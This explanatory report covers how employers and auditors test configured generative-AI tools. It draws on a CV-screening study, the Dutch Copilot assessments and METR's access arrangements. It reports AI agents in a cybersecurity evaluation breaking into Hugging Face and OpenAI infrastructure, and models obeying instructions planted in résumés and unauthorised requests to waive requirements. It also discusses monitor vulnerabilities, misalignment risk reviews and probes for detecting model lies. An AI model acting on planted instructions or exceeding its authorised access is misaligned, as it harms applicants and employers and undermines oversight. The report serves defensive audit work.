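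Some individual scores nevertheless differed widely. After a mid-level IT résumé had lost two required qualifications, GPT-OSS gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname the study classed as protected, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Both names had scored 85 on the baseline. DeepSeek gave a surgeon's résumé 30 under the protected-group name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Nemotron instead scored a lawyer's résumé higher under the protected-group name, at 78 compared with 55 for the comparison name.

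How much these gaps matter depends on the pass mark. If an employer used the pass mark that best matched each model's decisions, the IT and legal résumés would each pass under one name and fail under the other. The surgeon's résumé would fail under both names, despite having the largest gap. The researchers picked these cases from thousands of scores after the fact, so some of the differences may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the name.

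A parallel test produced a clearer result. It used 400 first names common in the United States, divided into ten groups by sex and five ethnic categories. After correction for the number of tests, 29 comparisons between groups were significant, all of them in Nemotron's scores. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues summarise their findings as little or no bias in any of the models. This understates the differences in Nemotron's scores, which would matter to an employer choosing between the four models.

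The researchers also asked the models to invent names for people in each occupation. Women made up less than 0.3% of the invented orthopaedic surgeons and more than 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Models that score real applicants fairly evenly can still produce stereotyped examples for a training course or recruitment brochure, which is another reason to audit the task as well as the model.

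### Security: who may change a decision

A recruiter may be allowed to request an assessment but not to waive a requirement, while a senior administrator may be allowed to do both. The same request can therefore be legitimate or an attack, depending on who sends it.

In the main test, an ordinary user asked the tool to drop a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied about 65% of the time. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt stated which users could make exceptions and the application supplied the user's identity separately. An outright ban on changes worked equally well but would have stopped legitimate exceptions. Compliance fell to about 1% when the researchers also replaced the spaces in the user's text with a special character, so that the models could tell the request from the rules.

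Roy and colleagues then checked whether authorised requests still worked. With both protections in place, three of the four models accepted every authorised request, and the fourth accepted them much more often than unauthorised ones. Users who falsely claimed in their request to be administrators rarely succeeded.

Defences against instructions planted in résumés worked much less evenly across models. The planted text was a demand for a place on the shortlist, a claim that a manager had approved an exception, or a request to accept related experience as sufficient. Without protection, three of the four models often followed these instructions. A warning that résumés contain evidence, not instructions, alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS. MiniMax and DeepSeek improved considerably when the researchers combined the warning with the special character, but Nemotron still followed the planted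 instructions. The paper's introduction describes a fall from about 96% to below 6% for this kind of attack, but that can't apply to every model.

All these attacks used fixed wording, and adaptive attackers usually do much better. The study also relied on the model to follow rules in its prompt. Roy and colleagues argue that the application should enforce permissions for actions with serious consequences. For example, it could refuse to record an exception from an account without permission to make one.

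### Why stated reasons need a separate check

Many screening tools give a reason for each decision, and staff may rely on it when they review the result. Roy and colleagues compared the models' assessments with and without an attempted manipulation in 2,191 cases where the model had originally decided against what the attacker wanted. The manipulation reversed the decision in 93 cases, and in all 93 the justification also had a new problem.

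That perfect score is not very surprising, because the résumé had not changed and the attacker had no authority, so any reason for the new decision had to misdescribe the résumé, invoke an invalid exception or contradict the decision. Which of these happened matters more than the score. In one example, the model changed a rejection to a shortlisting and also changed its record of the qualifications from "not met" to "met". The decision and the reason agreed, so a reviewer who read only those would have noticed nothing wrong. In another, the model rejected a candidate but gave reasons for shortlisting them.

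Reasons can also be wrong when the decision doesn't change, as happened in 8 of the other 2,098 cases (0.4%). A test that counted only changed decisions would have missed all eight.

An auditor should compare a sample of the tool's stated reasons with the original résumés. The record should distinguish candidates who have a required qualification from those for whom somebody waived the requirement, because both may be shortlisted. Even accurate reasons show only that the output is consistent with the evidence, not how the model reached its decision.

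### Why audit the configuration and not just the model

Roy and colleagues' results show how much can change while the model stays the same. Auditors testing the model alone would have had to choose one way of asking and one set of permission rules, and their conclusion would have depended on that choice.

The study also offers little support for choosing one "best" model. Nemotron was the most consistent, with 98.7% agreement between its scores and its own shortlisting decisions. But it was also the only model with significant gaps between American names and the only one that kept following instructions in résumés, so an employer that chose a model for its consistency might get the worst security of the four.

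AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* makes the same case for generative AI applications in general, because they differ in how much error is acceptable and in the data and software they connect to.

The main argument against auditing configurations is cost. One audit of a base model can serve thousands of employers, while an audit of a configuration serves one and goes out of date when the settings change. Some faults also come from the model itself, and auditors can best find them by testing it directly. But an employer doesn't have to repeat the whole audit of the model. It can concentrate on the parts its own choices affect, such as prompts, pass marks, permissions and document stores, and share the cost of testing the rest with other customers. Institutions in Singapore and the Netherlands have each tried a form of shared testing.

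### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. In February 2025 the two launched a pilot that matched organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to IMDA, 16 testers worked with 17 organisations. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports ten industries and more than 100 participants.

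The rules nearly matched the definition of an audit of a configured tool. Each tool had to use at least one generative model and be in use or intended for use, which ruled out experiments. An outside organisation had to run technical tests rather than review procedures, and the tests had to cover the application, not only the underlying model. These rules guaranteed some independence but set no minimum level of access, so "externally tested" could mean anything from sending a few prompts to examining a tool's document store and logs.

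The organisers published 17 case studies and a main report on 29 May 2025. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, one general finding was that people with relevant expertise were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. An employer therefore can't rely on testing software alone for an audit.

The pilot led to a set of voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit. The version described in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. It does not list unequal treatment of different groups separately, so an employer using it to audit a CV sorter would need to add paired-input tests.

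The pilot's three stated aims were to develop testing norms, encourage a market for outside testing and improve testing software. It was not set up to decide which tools should go ahead. Some of the tools were already in use, so a test could lead to repairs but could not prevent the launch. The pilot is therefore better evidence that outside firms can test real tools than that such testing stops bad ones.

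A successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and still matches organisations with testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists reducing barriers to the adoption of generative AI as one of the sandbox's aims. This aim is reasonable, but it gives the organisers an interest in showing that tools can pass.

### The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

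Dutch universities and colleges instead had one organisation assess a product for all of them. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of the paid education version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A DPIA is a procedure under European privacy law for identifying risks to people before an organisation starts processing their data. The assessment therefore concentrated on privacy, although it also covered some questions of accuracy.

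Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot* reports that Eindhoven University of Technology had already started a SURF-coordinated pilot with 50 employees in May 2024, alongside twenty other institutions. Pilots like this limit the number of people at risk while an assessment continues, but they still use those people's real data.

SURF and outside privacy experts published the first assessment in December 2024. According to Computable, the 213-page report identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. SLM Rijk, a government unit that manages contracts with large technology suppliers, came to a similar conclusion for central government. Its *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) attributes the four high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency about how it handles personal data. People could not fully exercise their right to see data about themselves,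 and organisations could not ensure that the data were accurate or properly control what Microsoft did with them. SLM Rijk had asked Microsoft for remedies several times but had received no concrete commitments.

SLM Rijk concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, though small, controlled pilots could continue. It also started assessing Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights, but stopped because the method did not suit a general-purpose system. This difficulty is common with assistants, because they can draft and summarise anything and so have no single decision to examine. With a CV sorter, for example, an assessor can ask whom it might wrongly reject. The best way around this is probably to assess a few specific uses separately.

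Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reports that staff and students could use the product only if their institution allowed it, and that SURF advised institutions to refuse because of the assessment. SURF said it would withdraw the advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks.

SURF then commissioned a revised assessment from Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, and published it in September 2025. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the testers used Copilot on Windows, on Macs and in browsers while intercepting its network traffic. They recorded 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic messages that software sends about how people use it. They also relied on Microsoft's documentation and its answers to their questions, including an explanation of empty fields in the data it had released. Prompts and answers alone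 could not have provided this evidence, because a chat window doesn't show what data the software sends back to its maker.

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks and nine low ones, in place of the four high risks. One medium risk is that Copilot may generate inaccurate or incomplete personal data. The other is that Microsoft keeps data about how people use the service for 18 months, with names replaced by codes. Privacy Company warned that the low ratings hold only if institutions take the recommended precautions, such as blocking access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and monitoring the quality of Copilot's work. It also warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

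In one test described by PPC Land, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same source for all of them, one of ten articles stored in the test environment. The link would have led to a real document, much as with the legal research tools. This example shows that such failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

The testers also could not properly judge one of Microsoft's safeguards, a filter intended to stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their workplace messages. Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not adjust it or switch it off. Without that option, an auditor can't easily tell whether the filter blocked a missing answer or the model failed to produce one.

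After the revision, SURF no longer advised institutions to avoid Copilot entirely, but recommended caution and a separate decision for each type of use. Michael Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the advice was unchanged after another reassessment in May 2026. Kimmijser stresses that responsible use is possible, but also confirms that both medium risks remain.

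Institutions have since made different choices. In September 2026 the University of Twente announced a pilot for 250 employees. Kuipers (2026) reports in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that Henk Swaters, the university's head of information security, cited the thorough data protection assessment as a reason to go ahead despite the remaining risks. Staff were already using AI tools that the university did not provide, and Swaters preferred to offer a supervised alternative. His argument is fair, because refusing to approve any tool may leave staff using ones that nobody has audited.

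By contrast, the IT director of Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences told van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*, that the university had restricted Copilot because changes to the product's terms and functions meant it could no longer sufficiently guarantee safe use. The university did not attribute the restriction to SURF's assessment. It had been using the Copilot included in its standard Microsoft package, while SURF assessed a paid add-on, so the two decisions do not necessarily contradict each other.

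The Dutch case is the strongest evidence here that an assessment can change both a roll-out and a product. Microsoft published more documentation and improved people's access to their data after months of negotiation with SURF and the government. A single college would probably have had much less influence. But a national assessment can't cover each institution's own settings. Copilot's access to files depends on each employee's existing permissions, so a salary folder accidentally left open to all staff becomes much easier to find. SLM Rijk told government bodies to put their access controls in order before using the tool, and only the bodies themselves could check whether they had.

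### What case reports can and cannot show

Case reports are good at revealing problems that testing a model alone would miss. Roy and colleagues' pass marks, the reused source in Copilot's answers and the undocumented filter all depended on how somebody had built or set up the tool. One well-documented failure is enough to justify testing for it elsewhere.

Published audits are a poor guide to how common such problems are. Organisations that volunteer for outside testing probably have better tools, or more confidence in them, than those that don't. Clients may also control what becomes public. Privacy Company, for example, published its summary with SURF's permission. If employers abandon tools that fail audits and don't publish the results, the published audits will make tools look safer than they are. Published audits could also overstate the problems, since dramatic failures attract more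 attention than clean results.

Results are also hard to compare, even for the same product. Microsoft 365 Copilot passed an external audit in 2026 with no adverse findings, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*, while the Dutch assessors still saw two medium risks. These results don't contradict each other because the external audit used ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, whereas the Dutch assessors examined what happens to people's data. The certificate is also not proof that Copilot's answers are accurate.

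Two government assessments from other countries are similarly hard to compare. A 245-page study by the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It (2026), includes scenarios in which the tool helps with citizens' cases. The Public Service Commission's *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers one New Zealand agency's own proposed use. A risk that is low for internal notes may be high for decisions about citizens, so different ratings need not mean that either assessor made a mistake.

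An audit's coverage can also be incomplete, and even a careful privacy assessment does not replace simulated attacks. The high risks in the first Dutch assessment came mainly from a lack of transparency. The following month, security researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak, the flaw that let outsiders extract data from Copilot with one email.

Reports would be easier to compare if auditors gave the product version, the settings, the source of the test tasks and the raw counts, as well as an overall rating. Until that is normal practice, an employer can reuse the tests from a case report but may get different results.

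## How auditors get access to a system

How much an auditor can find out depends on the access that the vendor and the model's developer agree to give. The Dutch assessors, for example, could record the data Copilot sent to Microsoft but couldn't switch off the filter they wanted to check. Auditors get access by five main routes, and a thorough audit combines several.

| Route | What the auditor can test | What the auditor takes on trust |
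|---|---|---|
| Public or private interface to the model | How the base model responds to large numbers of inputs | That the vendor's product uses the same model with similar settings |
| Test account in the employer's own configuration | What staff will experience, including the effects of prompts, documents and permissions | What happens on the vendor's servers |
| Supervised work on the vendor's premises | Logs, code and internal workings, as far as the vendor opens them | That the material is complete |
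| Tests the vendor runs for the auditor | Potentially anything, including the model's internals | That the vendor tested the right version and returned every result |
| Documents under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the vendor's methods support its claims | That the documents are accurate and up to date |

A public interface lets an auditor's software send thousands of requests cheaply, which suits paired inputs. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safety filters can hide a model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a statistically significant finding. A developer can lift these restrictions on a private interface and provide information such as output probabilities. With either interface, the auditor tests the base model, not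 the CV sorter built on it.

For most employers, a test account is the best starting point because it gives the auditor access to the tool as configured. It should look like any other staff account, since a vendor that can recognise the auditor could give that account a better model. The auditor also needs the vendor's written permission before simulating attacks, because the standard terms of service may forbid them.

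Working inside a company takes longer to arrange but can reveal much more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, lists two examples on its *Updates* page. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found vulnerabilities.

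If a vendor won't give outsiders access to a system, it may still agree to run the auditor's tests itself. The auditor should then ask for every raw output, not a summary, and repeat a sample of the tests through an ordinary account. The auditor should also send the test questions as late as possible and keep some back, because the vendor could otherwise tune the system to them.

Auditors can use a vendor's documents to check whether it had good grounds for its claims, but not to see how the tool behaves. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let it judge the redactions as well as the report.

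A vendor that builds on another company's model often has no better access to that model than its customers do. It can offer its own code, prompts and logs, but an auditor who needs the weights or the training data has to ask the developer for them.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the outputs give little indication of where the remaining failures are. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and use this to guide the search for failures. The auditor can also train the model a little further. If it then readily gives dangerous instructions that it used to refuse, its safety training probably hid the knowledge without removing it.

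Black-box access also makes faults hard to trace. As with Copilot's filter, the auditor may not know whether a filter or the model itself withheld an answer, and an attacker would need different methods to get past each. The auditor also cannot rely on the tool's own explanation.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they want to make. If changing a name on a CV changes the decision, the auditor can show the fault without seeing the model's weights. Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. An auditor with black-box access can't say with confidence that a model has no hidden trigger, and even white-box methods offer no guarantee. Employers mostly ask about ordinary use, and black-box tests of the configured tool can answer those questions reasonably well.

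Companies have four main objections to giving auditors more access.

Giving auditors access to a system can expose the developer's trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing and training as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Even grey-box access can reveal secrets, because someone can work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms.

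**Security of the weights.** A developer can't recall stolen weights, and auditors are a natural target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse them an interface for analysing the model while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

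**Privacy.** Logs and training data may contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit. Many tests of a workplace tool can use invented records instead. For real data, auditors could use a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that runs an analysis without exposing the data to them. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient.

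Safeguards take up the time of skilled staff, and a company may have few people who know how to set them up. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle communication with the auditor, and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards from other industries can probably deal with the security and staffing problems. They propose accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an auditor opens, and on-site rooms for reading documents. Their argument is persuasive for a large developer and a specialist auditor. Cost remains a serious obstacle for an employer with 200 licences, because a developer is unlikely to set up a reading room for such a small customer.

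### Access and assurance levels

Two papers from January 2026 propose defined levels to replace vague phrases such as "independently tested". Both are about auditing the developers of the most advanced models, not the tools employers use.

Charnock and colleagues start from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. They divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access, which they believe match three phrases in the code.

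| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with much greater capabilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

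Under this reading, "best practice" is the lowest level, so an employer shouldn't be too impressed if a developer claims to follow it.

The length of access matters as much as the level. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may get anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days before release. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who has a model's weights for three days may learn less than one who has a good interface for a month, because a bespoke test usually needs several rounds of correction.

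Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

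Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when the paper came out, so even the best audits relied partly on trust. A vendor that says an audit has proved its base model safe is therefore claiming too much. An employer can ask which level the developer's latest audit reached.

Access has improved since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. These arrangements are voluntary, so companies can still decide who gets access and on what terms.

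### How the terms shape the findings

Two of METR's 2026 investigations show how much the terms of access matter. An employer's auditor could face the same problems, although neither investigation concerned a workplace tool.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

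The original plan was for only two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. According to METR (2026), the investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, the investigators said that the data were still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. METR believes that the broader data greatly strengthened the final report. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had to base their conclusions on a partial record selected by OpenAI.

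The inquiry was also narrow. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned repairs. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded well. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason to doubt their findings.

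The second case is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In that August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). The reviewers relied entirely on the report's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

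The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring more.

Confidential evidence can also help a company's case. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating research, and would probably have disagreed with the company if it had relied on the report alone. Auditors therefore can't assume that missing evidence is unfavourable to the company.

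Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after receiving its comments but changed none of their conclusions. The veto is still a problem because if a company can block critical reviews, the ones that do appear will tend to be favourable, even if the company doesn't change them.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say that information had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. This is a sensible compromise because it protects the company's secrets while letting METR tell readers whether the redactions matter.

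### Checking that staff get the model the auditor tested

A good audit result is of little use if staff use a different model from the one audited. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service, which forwards requests to models, that secretly substitutes a different model to save money. A vendor may also change the model for good reasons but forget to tell customers.

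The simplest way to check that a tool is the version that was audited is to compare the version number in its logs with the one in the audit report. This catches changes the vendor reports honestly but not deception, because the vendor sets the version number. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can check much more reliably by comparing the hash of its model file with the hash of the file the auditor tested. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

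When a model runs on someone else's servers, an auditor can check whether it has changed by asking it the same questions during the audit and again later, then comparing the answers statistically. Suppose the original model answers yes to a borderline question 70% of the time and a cheaper one answers yes 50% of the time. If the vendor switches entirely to the cheaper model, 100 answers from each period will usually be enough to show a significant difference (z of about 2.9). But if the vendor sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the rate falls only to 68%, and the auditor would need about 4,100 answers from each period for even a 50% chance of a significant result.

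Combining many questions makes the test more sensitive, but a new standing instruction or document could still change the answers even if the model stays the same. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the repeated questions and send them to the original model. Anthropic considers output alone an unreliable way to tell which model produced it, even when the responses are good.

Cryptography offers a stronger check. The provider first commits to a particular model, much like sealing it in an envelope. It then supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced a given response, without revealing the weights. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computing for a response. At that rate, proving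 one response in a hundred would add about 70% to 95% to the computing needed for all hundred.

Such a proof also has limits that faster computers won't remove. The auditor must record the provider's commitment during the audit to have something to compare later proofs with. A proof about the model also doesn't show that the vendor has kept the same filters or document search.

For now, most employers will have to rely on version numbers, a contractual duty to report changes, and occasional retests through ordinary staff accounts. These checks should catch most accidental substitutions, but a vendor determined to cheat could probably evade them.

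### Terms for the purchase contract

An employer has the most influence before it signs. The METR cases and the proposals for audits of developers suggest several terms worth asking for:

- **A realistic test environment.** The vendor provides test accounts with the employer's own settings, permits simulated attacks on them and allows enough time to repeat tests after a repair.
- **Notice of changes.** The vendor names the base model and its version, gives notice before changing either, and keeps the old version available for a few weeks so that the auditor can compare the two.
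- **Logs and documents.** The employer can export its logs, and the auditor can see the vendor's full test results and put questions to the staff who produced them.
- **Protection of test material.** The vendor may not use the auditor's questions to train or tune the tool.
- **No veto.** The vendor may correct factual errors and redact its own secrets by a fixed deadline, but it may not change the conclusions. The auditor may disclose that redactions took place and whether they matter.
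- **Consequences.** The employer may delay the roll-out, restrict the tool or cancel without penalty if the audit finds a serious fault that the vendor doesn't repair.

The contract should also require the vendor to say in writing when the model's developer withholds information, instead of answering on the developer's behalf. A small employer may not win all these terms alone, but it can negotiate jointly with others, as Dutch universities did through SURF.

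### What the audit report should disclose

As Brundage and colleagues recommend, an audit report should state its scope, results, level of assurance, and the conditions under which its findings remain valid. It should also list the access routes used, the version tested, the dates, who selected the data, and what the auditor asked for but did not get. The report should name whoever paid for the audit and whoever could change the text before publication.

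This takes only a paragraph. An invented example for the email assistant might read:

"We tested version 4.2 through two ordinary staff accounts from 2 to 20 November 2026. We saw the employer's prompts, permissions and logs, but not the model's weights or training data. We asked the vendor for its prompt-injection test results, and it sent a two-page summary it had written. The employer paid for the audit. The vendor read a draft and removed one paragraph about its filters, on which our security conclusions partly depend. Our findings no longer apply if the vendor changes the base model or the employer lets the assistant send mail without approval."

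## Experiments on what auditors find with more or less access

Arguments about access mostly concern what an auditor could do in principle with a model's internals or training data, but a few experiments have measured what auditors find. The researchers plant a fault in a model, or choose a property they can measure exactly, then compare auditors with different access or tools. None tested a workplace tool, but the experiments can help an employer judge which kinds of access are worth negotiating for.

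### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, argue that the debate about access overlooks an auditor's need for enough queries to the model and enough computing power to analyse the answers. They varied access, queries and computing power in three audit tasks. They used a probe in place of a human auditor. The probe was a small neural network that they trained on cases with known answers and then tested on new ones. They increased computing power by using a larger probe.

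A model produces its output in a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. With the least access, the probe received only the output. The researchers then added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, and after that the layers, starting with the one closest to the output.

In the first task, which resembles a bias audit, the probe had to estimate the difference between two groups' average results from a classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each took five numbers, one of which marked group membership, and returned a yes or a no. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's answers, half from each group.

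More queries helped much more than deeper access. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the layers reduced it by only 1 to 3. These figures come from the best of 64 runs for each combination, so an auditor with a single attempt would probably do somewhat worse. The smallest probes could not make good use of 100 queries, partly because the size limit left some of them with layers only one or two units wide.

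The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor needs only the outputs to measure it. Chance limits how precisely the auditor can do this. By the z-test formula given earlier, with selection rates near 50%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group, but only about 1 point with 5,000. An employer auditing a CV sorter for bias should therefore ask the vendor for a higher limit on requests before asking to see inside the model.

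### Detecting falsified answers

A vendor that runs tests for an auditor could return false results. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, a dishonest developer instead reported the model's response to a similar input on which the model had reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence. A vendor could similarly report the result for a slightly stronger CV whenever its tool rejected the one the auditor had sent.

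The researchers measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every answer a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen falsified answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random averages 0.5.

A probe that saw only the model's decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. An auditor who doesn't already know how the model treats a particular applicant can't tell whether "reject" is the model's real answer.

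Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, partly because the average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which stayed near chance at every level of access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. The layer closest to the input probably helped because it retained traces of what the model had actually processed.

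How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side experiment, the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite decision and ignored confidence. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases, so their raw scores were close to zero, and a probe with access to the scores detected the falsification almost perfectly. The researchers did not test a developer who also fabricates the activations. They argue, plausibly, that consistently faking many layers is harder than changing one answer.

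The simulated auditor had only one way to query the model, but a real auditor can also repeat some of the tests through an ordinary staff account. This could expose a false report without access to the model's internals.

### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing collection in which users ask whether a simple statement is true. In some, a system prompt told the model to deceive the user. One model, for instance, described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a type of food. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

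The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one layer and 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without the layer. Adding the other five layers helped little, and a probe 25 times as large improved the score by at most 0.035. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, access to a single layer is still grey-box access, so a developer could provide most of the benefit without handing over the weights.

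The narrow advantage for access is an average, and results differed widely between models. For Qwen, the single layer scored 0.98 and the larger number of transcripts scored 0.88. For Llama, the single layer scored higher by 0.94 to 0.92. The two tied at 0.93 for Gemma, and the transcripts scored higher for Mistral, by 0.88 to 0.85. A rule about access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

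The comparison also understates what an auditor can learn from text. The text-only probe received a compressed count of the words in each reply and could not check whether Bishkek is a city. A person with an encyclopedia would catch that lie, and so would the accuracy tests described earlier, which count a false answer as an error whether or not the model could have given the right one.

With all the layers and 3,000 training transcripts, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when they were tested on new kinds of lie. These included denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, deliberately choosing the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and giving a false self-description. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance, compared with 0.57 and 0.56 when they used only the text and word probabilities. Training on more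 transcripts also made the probes that used layers slightly worse on new lies, on average.

The likely reason is that the probes learned something specific to the original lies. Those lies all followed an instruction to deceive, and the researchers recorded the activations with that instruction in place, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. An employer should therefore ask a vendor who advertises a lie detector which kinds of lie it was tested on, and whether any of those kinds were missing from its training.

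Even a detector with a score of 0.92 can flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, the detector will catch about 63% of the lies. Among 10,000 replies with 100 lies, it would catch about 63 lies and wrongly flag 495 honest replies.

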